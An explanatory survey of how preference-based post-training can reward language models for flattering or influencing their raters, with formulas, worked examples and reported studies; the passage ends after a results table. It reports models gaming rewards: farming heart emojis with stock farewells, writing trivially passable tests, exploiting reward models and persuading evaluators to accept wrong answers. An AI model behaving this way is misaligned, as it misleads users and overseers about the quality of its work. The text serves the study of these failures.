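# When Post-Training Gives a Language Model an Incentive to Influence Its Raters

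## How ratings train a model, and when influencing a rater pays

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During pre-training, developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. During post-training, they turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. In much of post-training, people compare or rate the model's responses, and training makes the kinds of response they favoured more common.

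A model can earn higher ratings by giving better answers or by influencing its raters, for instance by flattering them or gradually changing what they expect of an answer. Whether a training pipeline rewards this influence depends on who gives the ratings, whether the same person rates again, and which ratings count towards which responses.

### From text-completer to rated assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows what post-training changes by comparing how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pre-trained, named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been post-trained, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

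Later post-training recipes build on the one in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a post-trained version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends). The contractors then ranked different responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The team used those rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how the contractors would judge the response. The last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The model trained on the example answers wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made the model more likely to write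 the kinds of response that scored well.

The ratings had a large effect. The contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. Here, "rater" means anyone whose judgement feeds into training, whether a paid annotator or a user of the product.

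Getting from rankings to a number takes an assumption about how people choose. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual one, the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a score r, and the probability that a rater picks response A over response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

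Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other is chosen about 73% of the time. Training sets the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The raters' reasons aren't available to it, so if raters prefer clearer answers and also slightly favor answers that compliment them, both clarity and compliments raise an answer's score.

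In the reinforcement learning stage the model under training goes by the name of the policy, because one can see it as a rule that gives every possible response some probability. The algorithm raises the policy's average score, minus a penalty for straying from the starting model:

average of r − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, used a penalty of this form. Developers use the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement and is least accurate on responses unlike any that people rated.

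Chi and colleagues also give an exact formula for the policy that maximises this expression. It multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the policy. Suppose raters see a plain answer and the same answer with a compliment in front, and choose the complimented version 60% of the time. The best-fitting score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of the complimented version by 1.5^10, or about 58. If the starting model chose the plain version nine times out of ten, the optimal policy chooses the complimented one more than 85% of the time. With β = 1, the figure is about 14%, up from 10%. Real training runs stop somewhere short of the optimum, but they move the policy in the same direction.

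So the penalty limits the size of a change, whether the change is good or bad. It can also be hard to set. In the experiments of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), an agent played a teacher talking to a simulated student. A separate program scored the sentiment of the student's replies, and that score was the agent's reward. Once the agent had found a strategy with a high enough reward, a fixed penalty per token no longer restrained it, while a penalty strong enough to do so kept it from learning anything. The experimenters then gave the agent a fixed budget of divergence for each episode. The agent used some of that budget early on to settle into mutual silence, which exploited the reward and took little further divergence to maintain.

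Post-training recipes have grown since 2022. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs, and then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is right. By 2026, several developers were training specialist models and then distilling them into one. Human preference is therefore one ingredient among several. In some stages, a grader, which is a program or another model, scores responses in place of a person. When the grader only checks arithmetic, there is no rater to influence.

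### Comparisons without a reward model, and reactions from users

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, starts from the same comparisons and skips the separate reward model. For each pair in the data it adjusts the policy so that the response the rater chose gains probability relative to the one the rater rejected, with the starting model as the baseline. The quantity that training makes small, for each pair, is

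−log σ( β × [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))] )

where π is the policy, π₀ the starting model and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Chi and colleagues derive this by solving the formula for the best policy backwards, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy, and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry fit. In theory, then, DPO and the reward-model route arrive at the same place, and the compliment that won 60% of its comparisons gets the same 58-fold boost. Leaving out the reward model saves a good deal of machinery. It does nothing about whatever swayed the rater.

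Companies with a chat product can also draw judgements from their users' behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart emoji that users of Meta's AI chatbot can attach to a response. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with a heart to 10%, and trained a classifier to predict whether a heart would follow from up to ten turns of the conversation, the latest prompt and the response. The predicted probability then served as a reward during reinforcement learning, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. This is the InstructGPT recipe with reactions in place of comparisons. It also changes who does the rating, since an annotator often judges a reply to somebody else's question, whereas a user who taps a heart is judging a reply to their own.

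Developers give such signals different weights. In *CharacterFlywheel*, another Meta team, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), tested five user signals for a social chatbot, including whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. They kept two, continued conversation and the thumbs-up, and used them only to pick good responses from a batch of candidates for the model to imitate. Annotators' preferences remained the main reward. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the company's April 2025 update of GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a further reward signal. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or the person's interests. OpenAI had changed several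 things at once and gave only an early assessment, so its account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

### Immediate and lasting influence

A response exerts immediate influence when it raises its own rating in some way other than by being better. For example, a man asks a chatbot about the speech he has written for his sister's wedding, which is ten minutes too long. The chatbot calls the speech moving but doesn't mention its length, and the man gives the reply a thumbs-up.

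Lasting influence changes a person in a way that raises their later ratings. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot about medicines has always wanted a source for each claim. Then one reply persuades her that most sources on medicines are out of date and that she can do without them. She may think no better of that reply, but the next week she gives a thumbs-up to answers without sources, which she would once have given a thumbs-down.

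A single response can have both immediate and lasting influence, and the two can be hard to tell apart, since a compliment may please a rater now and also leave them better disposed tomorrow. Immediate influence raises the rating of the response that exerted it, while lasting influence raises the ratings of other responses, perhaps ones that a later version of the model will write.

The heart-emoji experiment includes a clear example of immediate influence. Han and colleagues trained one version with a small weight on predicted hearts and another with three times that weight. In a live test with users, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% and 28% respectively. They also found that optimizing too hard for this reward produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so a warm farewell is a good way to get one regardless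 of the quality of the answer. The 28% increase combines influence with any real improvement, since the replies also became more positive and bubbly, and some users may simply have liked them better. It isn't evidence for or against lasting influence, because a count of hearts doesn't show whether earlier replies had changed the people who left them.

Before chatbots were common, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) warned in *Alignment of Language Agents* of "feedback tampering", where an agent manipulates a human into giving it more positive feedback. Their examples of manipulation include charming people with praise or superficial sympathy. They thought that training on human preferences might help to penalise manipulation, provided the person judging could avoid falling for it, and suggested that one person might talk to the agent while another evaluated it. This arrangement makes flattering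 the person in the conversation less effective, but the evaluator can still be swayed by anything that works on a reader of the transcript, such as a confident tone.

Lasting influence isn't always bad. A patient explanation of how averages mislead may make someone harder to fool, and that person may then rate careful answers more highly. This also meets the definition. Whether a change in a person is welcome is a difficult ethical question, but whether training rewards the change is a separate question that is usually easier to settle.

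### Incentives without intentions

Training gives a policy an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would raise the score. We can say this without assuming anything about what the model wants or plans. One of Lambert's introductory examples is a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. After many rounds it switches the heater on when the room is cold. In this sense, the reward gave the thermostat an incentive to heat a cold room.

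Kenton and colleagues similarly call an agent's communication manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the agent, and does so because the message bypassed their deliberation, put them in a faulty state of mind or put them under pressure. The benefit can be defined by the training objective, as lower loss or higher reward, and the definition does not require intent. Requiring a benefit separates influence that the objective encourages from plain error, which needs a different fix. The definition is broad, and they concede that it could cover a joke that depends on a moment's false belief.

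*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between present, hidden and revealed incentives. An incentive for a behaviour is present when the behaviour would raise the score. It is hidden if the learning method does not respond to it, so that the policy develops as though the gain did not exist, and revealed if the method does respond. Changing the learning method can therefore reveal a hidden incentive even if the ratings, the raters and the reward stay the same.

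Even a revealed incentive may not show up in a model's behaviour. The policy may never try the rewarded behaviour, or the gain may be too small to stand out from the noise in the ratings. A model may also flatter people without any incentive to do so, because its pre-training documents are full of flattery. Learning how a particular model behaves therefore requires testing it, because a finding about incentives describes only the direction in which training pushes.

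### Three questions about a pipeline

One can check whether a pipeline rewards influence on raters by tracing that influence from the response to the policy update. The response must be able to affect the judgement, that judgement must become reward, and that reward must fall in the response's credit window.

Whether a response can affect a judgement depends on who or what is judging, and when. Flattery can sway a person who reads the reply, but not a program that checks whether 17 × 23 comes to 391, and it cannot change a judgement that somebody recorded last year. A reward model has no feelings to flatter, but its scores reproduce the choices of people who do. If those people favoured answers that complimented them, a new compliment raises the score even though no person reads it. A response can therefore still influence its own score, indirectly, through the raters' earlier choices.

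Many judgements never become reward. If a developer trains a chatbot only on annotators' comparisons, a user's fondness for it doesn't change the policy. A company may also collect thumbs-up counts only to display them on a dashboard. Whether user reactions affect training therefore depends on what the developer does with the data after logging it.

The credit window is the set of ratings that can make a given response more or less likely in future. Its size depends largely on the episode, which is one unit of training experience, from the first prompt to the last reward counted for it. In the standard setup, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one completion, and the reward adjusts only that completion. Developers can also treat a conversation of several turns as one episode. A high rating for the fifth reply can then count in favour of the first reply, which helped bring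 it about. The window can be wider than the episode. Nie and colleagues trained only on the final response in a conversation, but they also compared each new version of the model with the current one in week-long tests on live users. Choosing between whole models based on a week of behaviour can favour replies whose effects appeared days later.

The answers correspond to the three states. If the response cannot affect the judgement, or the judgement never becomes reward, the pipeline contains no incentive for that piece of influence. If the response can affect the judgement and the judgement becomes reward, but outside the credit window, the incentive is hidden, though it may well be present because the ratings would rise. If the reward falls inside the window and outweighs any loss from the influence, the incentive is revealed.

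### A flattering reply, in numbers

In an invented example, ratings run from 0 to 1, and a user shows the policy a business plan. The policy can give a frank reply or a flattering one. The user partly sees through the flattery, so they rate the flattering reply c = 0.05 lower than they would have rated the frank one. But the flattery also leaves them better disposed, so every rating they give afterwards is d = 0.1 higher.

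Let k be the number of later ratings in the flattering reply's credit window, and p the probability that any one of them comes from this same person. On average k × p of them do, and each brings an extra d. Flattery pays when

k·p·d > c

With these values that means k·p > 0.5.

If one user returns every time, p is 1 and a single later rating is enough to favor flattery, because the gain of 0.1 exceeds the loss of 0.05. If ten raters take turns at random, p is 0.1 and the window must include at least six later ratings. If a thousand raters take turns, p is 0.001 and the window must include more than 500. If each episode consists of a single response, k is 0, so the left-hand side is 0 for every value of p and only the loss of 0.05 affects training.

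The returning user also gives an example of a hidden incentive. Suppose this user will rate 20 more responses. Flattery lowers the current rating by 0.05 but adds 20 × 0.1 = 2 to the later ratings, so the model has a large incentive to flatter. Training on single responses still favors the frank reply, because it doesn't credit a reply with any of the later ratings it affects. If the window includes just one later rating, the total for the flattering reply changes from −0.05 to +0.05, and training favors flattery even though the user and the rating scale are the same. With a thousand raters, the expected gain over the same 20 later ratings is only 20 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.002, far less than the 0.05 lost, so there is no incentive to flatter over that period.

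The formula counts all later ratings equally, but many reinforcement learning methods discount them, multiplying a reward t steps later by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, even an endless run of later ratings counts as no more than 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 undiscounted ratings. For the returning user, that is more than enough for flattery to increase total reward. For the thousand raters, it yields a gain of 0.0009, less than a fiftieth of the reward flattery gives up, and flattery would increase total reward only with γ above roughly 0.998. Training on single responses normally uses no discount, because there are no later rewards to discount. Influence that wears off has much the same effect as discounting, since d shrinks with each rating.

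The result is sensitive to c. In the example, rotating among a thousand raters removes the incentive to flatter even over 500 later ratings, because the flattery is clumsy enough to lose some reward. If subtler flattery lowers c to 0.001, the same rotation stops working after 10 later ratings. If flattery loses no reward, any chance of meeting the same rater again within the window is enough to create the incentive. A large pool of raters therefore dilutes the reward for lasting influence, but the less reward the policy loses by exerting that influence, the more dilution is needed.

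All of this concerns lasting influence. To bring in the immediate kind, write a for the effect of flattery on the reply's own rating, positive or negative. Flattery pays when

a + k·p·d > 0

In the example so far, a was −0.05. If the user instead enjoys the praise and does not see through it, a could be +0.05. Ending every episode after one response sets k to 0, and using a new rater for every rating sets p to 0. Either change removes the second term but leaves the 0.05, because a does not depend on k or p. A shorter episode or a bigger pool of raters therefore cannot remove this reward. The compliment that won 60% of its comparisons earned its reward this way. It needed only raters who, on average, liked it slightly, with no returning rater or second response. The sign of a changes when raters notice flattery and mark it down, or when they are replaced by something that flattery cannot influence.

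## Preference datasets collected before training

Many developers train on an offline preference dataset, a set of human comparisons between responses that is complete before the policy learns from it. Suppose a hundred people compare answers in May and a developer trains a model on their choices in June. Nothing the model writes in June can change those choices. If no later ratings enter training, d in the flattery formula is 0 for every rating used in training, and the model has no incentive to have a lasting influence on those raters, whichever learning method the developer uses.

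Developers usually work this way because of cost. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, notes that people could in principle give feedback on every response as the model learns, but that this is usually too expensive. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, give the same reason for replacing people with a reward model once they have labelled their batches.

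Raters can still change while they are labelling. Suppose a rater has 300 comparisons to label, and an answer in the fortieth persuades her that sources don't matter. Her remaining 260 labels will favor answers without sources, and a reward model trained on them will learn that preference. The persuasive answer gets credit only for comparison 40. So the dataset contains the effects of lasting influence but doesn't reward a policy for exerting it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could have a similar effect, for example if weeks of distressing material changed what raters reward. If many raters shifted in the same direction, averaging their labels wouldn't remove the effect. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no measurements yet.

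### What the labels already contain

The labels still record the immediate influence that responses had on the raters who read them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected an early dataset, HH-RLHF. Anthropic told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. It didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to score answers with links higher, whether or not the links work.

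Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in the helpfulness part of the same dataset. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model used those features to predict the workers' choices correctly in 71.3% of unseen pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. All else equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

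In a second test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred a persuasive, sycophantic reply to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though they weren't the users who held them. The test was severe because the workers had no internet access and each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

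Counting how often the preferred response is agreeable doesn't separate cases where the user is wrong from cases where the user is right and agreement is no fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore judged the user's claim as well as the response. They used a language model to score how agreeable each response was in three datasets, and this grader matched the majority of human labelers on 92% of 299 test items. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers act as users. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment draws annotators from five countries to capture a range of values.

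| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (more minus less) | Gap when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was justified, since the gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid. These margins are also unadjusted, so some of the winners may simply have been better answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators like agreement. That seems right for the average, but the Chatbot Arena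 figure for invalid moral claims is not small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded whether or not a claim is valid.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Training a policy on a slight preference can greatly amplify it. The compliment that won 60% of its comparisons had a reward advantage of about 0.405, enough to multiply its odds by 58 at a penalty weight of 0.1. A wrong answer that agrees with the user gains just as much if raters prefer it to a correction 60% of the time.

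The result changes quickly with the raters' preference. With the same penalty, and a model that starts out agreeing 10% of the time:

| Raters choose the wrong but agreeable reply | Its odds change by a factor of | The optimal policy gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1/58 | 0.2% of the time |
| 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 52% | 2.2 | 20% |
| 56% | 11 | 55% |
| 60% | 58 | 86% |

The 56% row corresponds to the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature. The 40% row shows the opposite case, in which raters lean slightly towards the truth and optimization nearly eliminates the error. The result depends on raters' net preference, after any penalty they give the agreeable reply for being wrong.

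These percentages are a guide to sensitivity, not forecasts. Bai and colleagues used a penalty weight of only 0.001, for which the formula would raise 1.5 to the power of 1,000. They thought the penalty had very little effect for most of training and might have been unnecessary. In a run like that, how far the policy moves depends more on the length of training than on the optimum.

### When training increases sycophancy

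Real models choose among a vast number of replies, some agreeable and excellent, others truthful and dull. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens in general. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For one prompt, the optimal policy changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Both it and the average run over the replies that the starting model would write. (They use β for the inverse of the penalty weight; the formula here keeps the earlier notation.) Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than correcting ones. Over a set of prompts, the average of these changes must be positive.

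For a reply that either agrees or doesn't, the change equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

where p is the starting rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) for agreeing and correcting replies. In the 60% example p is 0.1, m₁ is 57.7 and m₀ is 1, so the change is 0.09 × 56.7 / 6.67, or 0.765. This takes agreement from 10% to 86%, as before. The factor p(1 − p) also shows why a model that is sure of its facts has some protection. If it agreed only once in 10,000 replies, the same reward would bring it to about once in 170.

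When training is weak (a large β), the condition reduces to whether agreeing replies have the higher average reward. Strong training can reverse the answer, because e^(r/β) gives so much weight to the best-scoring replies. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 1% are so charming that they score 2. Agreeing replies do much worse on average, so a developer who checked only average rewards would expect agreement to fall. With β = 1, it does fall, from 10% to about 4%. With β = 0.1, the charming 1% get most of the weight, and agreement rises from 10% to 96%.

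Counting how often raters prefer agreement can also mislead. Shapira and colleagues show that if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap depends on the average log-odds of the agreeing reply winning. For example, if an agreeing reply beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but loses to a tenth, excellent correction 99% of the time, it wins 54% of all comparisons. But its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, so weak training on these choices would make the model slightly less agreeable.

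To measure how often rewards favor agreement, researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the best-scoring of several replies made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest, as the theory predicts. The replies came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so the percentage may differ for replies written without such instructions.

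This variation between prompts may help explain a puzzling result from Sharma and colleagues. Using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy, including repeating users' mistakes. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what they liked. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so the reward model can't have been the only source of sycophancy.

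A developer who can detect agreement with false beliefs can correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from rising, which subtracts β × ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing reply whenever that number is positive. In the 60% example, this penalty is 0.405, exactly the advantage the raters gave. Such agreement is hard to detect because a reply can endorse a belief by what it leaves out. A policy trained against a faulty detector may also learn to exploit its faults.

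They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the replies, because that person may share the misconception. Collecting the data before training doesn't rule this out. For example, the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF judged replies to their own messages.

### Fixed responses and new ones

Direct preference optimization trains on a fixed set of responses and labels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed the method so that training needs no new samples from the policy. As *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes, the method doesn't depend on how the responses were generated, so a different model may have written them. The policy learns which existing responses to favor and generalizes from them, but training doesn't score the new responses it would write.

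The raters' mistakes still affect training, and some get extra weight because the method gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks against the rater's choice. If the policy scores a correction 2 points above a flattering reply but the rater chose the flattering reply, the pair gets a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.12 if the rater had chosen the correction. A mistaken label in favor of flattery can therefore have about seven times the weight of a label that agrees with the policy's ranking.

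Reinforcement learning also searches for new replies that score well and makes them more likely, even if no rater has seen anything like them. To test how far such scores can be trusted, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, then trained a policy against one and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the policy higher than the second did, because the policy had begun to exploit the first model's peculiarities.

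In a separate test, their reward model made high-confidence errors on three comparisons, each time scoring a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading reply above an honest admission of ignorance. One of the misleading replies explained American presidential elections and got the number of electors wrong. People had written that reply, so it differed from the model-written text used to train the reward model. During reinforcement learning, a policy can find similar replies on its own. Some would also fool a human rater, exploiting a weakness in raters' judgment that the labels had recorded. Others would score well only with the reward model, which is a prediction error and influences nobody.

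A policy can get worse even without the search. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using direct preference optimization and two related methods. GPT-4 rated the summaries, and their quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting model. When the penalty for moving away was weak, quality often peaked after a quarter of the data. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern on HH-RLHF. The policy kept getting better at predicting which of two held-out responses people preferred, while the quality of its own responses peaked and then declined.

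One reason is that the training loss constrains only how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses change relative to each other. Suppose both start at 1%, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The loss improves, but 1.4 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) presents a related hypothesis, that methods using only old responses are more prone to over-optimization because they restrain the policy poorly. Fixed responses still give the policy less incentive to influence raters, because although it may drift into a new form of flattery, no score will reward it for doing so.

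### Collection in rounds

In practice, an "offline" preference dataset is often offline for only a week or a month. Bai and colleagues began with 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of replies from an early model. They collected another 52,000 on replies that a reward model had ranked best of several, usually 16. Then, for about five weeks, they had crowdworkers compare replies from newly trained models, which they updated roughly weekly, and gathered 22,000 more comparisons. In each round they mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. The weekly phase supplied less than a fifth of the helpfulness comparisons, so the models in it could not influence most of the judgements, which had already been collected.

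They did this because reward models had seen too few very good replies to tell them apart. In a controlled experiment, they trained one policy on 44,000 of the earliest comparisons and another on an equally large mixture from all three phases. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

More recent work finds that fresh data helps, within limits. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model stood in for human raters. The policies exploited their reward models less from round to round but never stopped entirely, and the gains shrank after the third round for most methods. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked far better than the alternatives. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025)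 warns that relying too heavily on on-policy data (feedback on responses the current model wrote) can destabilize training and make the model much worse. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) attributes a substantial part of the advantage of methods that keep generating new preference data to having an explicit reward model, so a developer may be able to get some of the benefit without going back to the raters.

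### What a new round reopens

Each round shows people the policy's newest ways of earning a high score. If a trick works only on the reward model, raters will mark it down, and the next reward model can learn from their labels. If it also works on people, the new labels will reinforce it. Fresh data therefore corrects a reward model's mistakes about its raters much better than it corrects the raters' own mistakes. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues measures only the first kind of correction, because it treats the simulated rater's judgments as correct. That rater also never changes, so the experiment can't measure lasting influence.

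Replies can have a lasting influence on human raters. Someone who reads one week's replies may judge the next week's differently, and those judgements will train a later model. But a label from the second week affects only the kinds of reply compared that week. The reply that changed the rater's judgement gets no credit for that change, so any incentive to influence raters stays hidden.

Comparisons weaken the incentive further. In the flattery example, a well-disposed user gave every later reply an extra 0.1. A rater who chooses between two replies can't reward both, and in the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability that either is chosen. A language model therefore gains nothing by making a rater more generous. To gain from lasting influence, it would have to shift the rater's taste toward the kind of reply it writes, for example by persuading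 someone to stop wanting sources and then leaving them out.

The way a developer chooses between models could reveal the incentive. Bai and colleagues often had several versions in use at once and compared them. If the same workers see two versions in the same week and one version changes their taste, they judge both by the new taste. The change helps the version that caused it only if that version's replies suit the new taste better. The week-long live tests that Nie and colleagues ran can credit a version with more of its effect on users, since a version that made its own users more enthusiastic could win on their later behavior.

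Raters' standards can also drift when a model isn't rewarded for changing them. Suppose one week's model happens to write unusually warm replies. The raters get used to them, and plain replies begin to seem curt. The raters then favor warmth in the next week's labels, which makes the next model warmer still.

Bai and colleagues briefly raise the possibility that their workers' expectations had changed after weeks with better models. This was one of three explanations they considered for why differences between their models looked smaller than in an earlier experiment. The others were a change in the mix of workers and a change in how the models generated text, and the team didn't separate the three. Their setup did allow for a shift in expectations. About 20 workers had supplied some 80% of the data when the team reviewed its workforce, and the team kept working with a select group of them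 throughout the project.

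## Episodes of a single response

When an episode is one prompt and one response, training doesn't reward a response for changing what its reader will want later, because later ratings belong to other episodes.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove in *MONA* that a short-sighted agent, trained only on its present reward, has an incentive to control that reward but not any later state or reward. A rater's future taste is part of a later state, so the agent has no incentive to influence it. Such an agent corresponds to the case where k is 0 in the flattery formula.

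In one of their experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. When training credited the first step with the reward from the second, the model learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured score was high, but its score on better, held-out tests was low. When training scored each step separately, the model had nothing to gain from writing easy tests, and its measured score was lower but its programs were much better. The tests stand in for a rater whose standards one response can lower for the next.

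The result holds only if the score does not depend on events after the response. Farquhar and colleagues found that the incentive could return when the overseer's approval depended on the action's consequences. It may also return when a developer chooses between finished models based on their users' later behavior.

### Reading comes before rating

Even when an episode is a single response, the rater reads the response before judging it, so the response can change the rater's beliefs in time to affect the rating. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can't fix sycophancy in a single reply, and that an agent trained with it can still gain reward by making a rater think its action will turn out well.

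A response can change a rater's standards and benefit from the change within one episode. In the earlier example, one reply persuaded a woman to stop wanting a source for each medical claim, and later replies got higher ratings as a result. Suppose instead that a single long reply opens by arguing that most sources on medicines are out of date, then gives four paragraphs of advice without any. If she accepts the opening, she judges the rest by her new standard and rates the reply higher. The persuasion went unrewarded when later replies got the benefit, but here it counts as immediate influence and is part of *a*, the effect of a response on its own rating.

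### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured immediate influence on real people, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the second, from the APPS dataset, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem (34 on average).

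The models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, had 7 billion parameters each and are long out of date. The team first trained them to imitate good answers and then applied reinforcement learning. For question answering they did this twice, using one reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how their evaluators tested programs. The evaluators wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the team rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This crude rule agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively).

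People then judged the models' work on 250 questions per task. For question answering, 35 native English speakers hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning.

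| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
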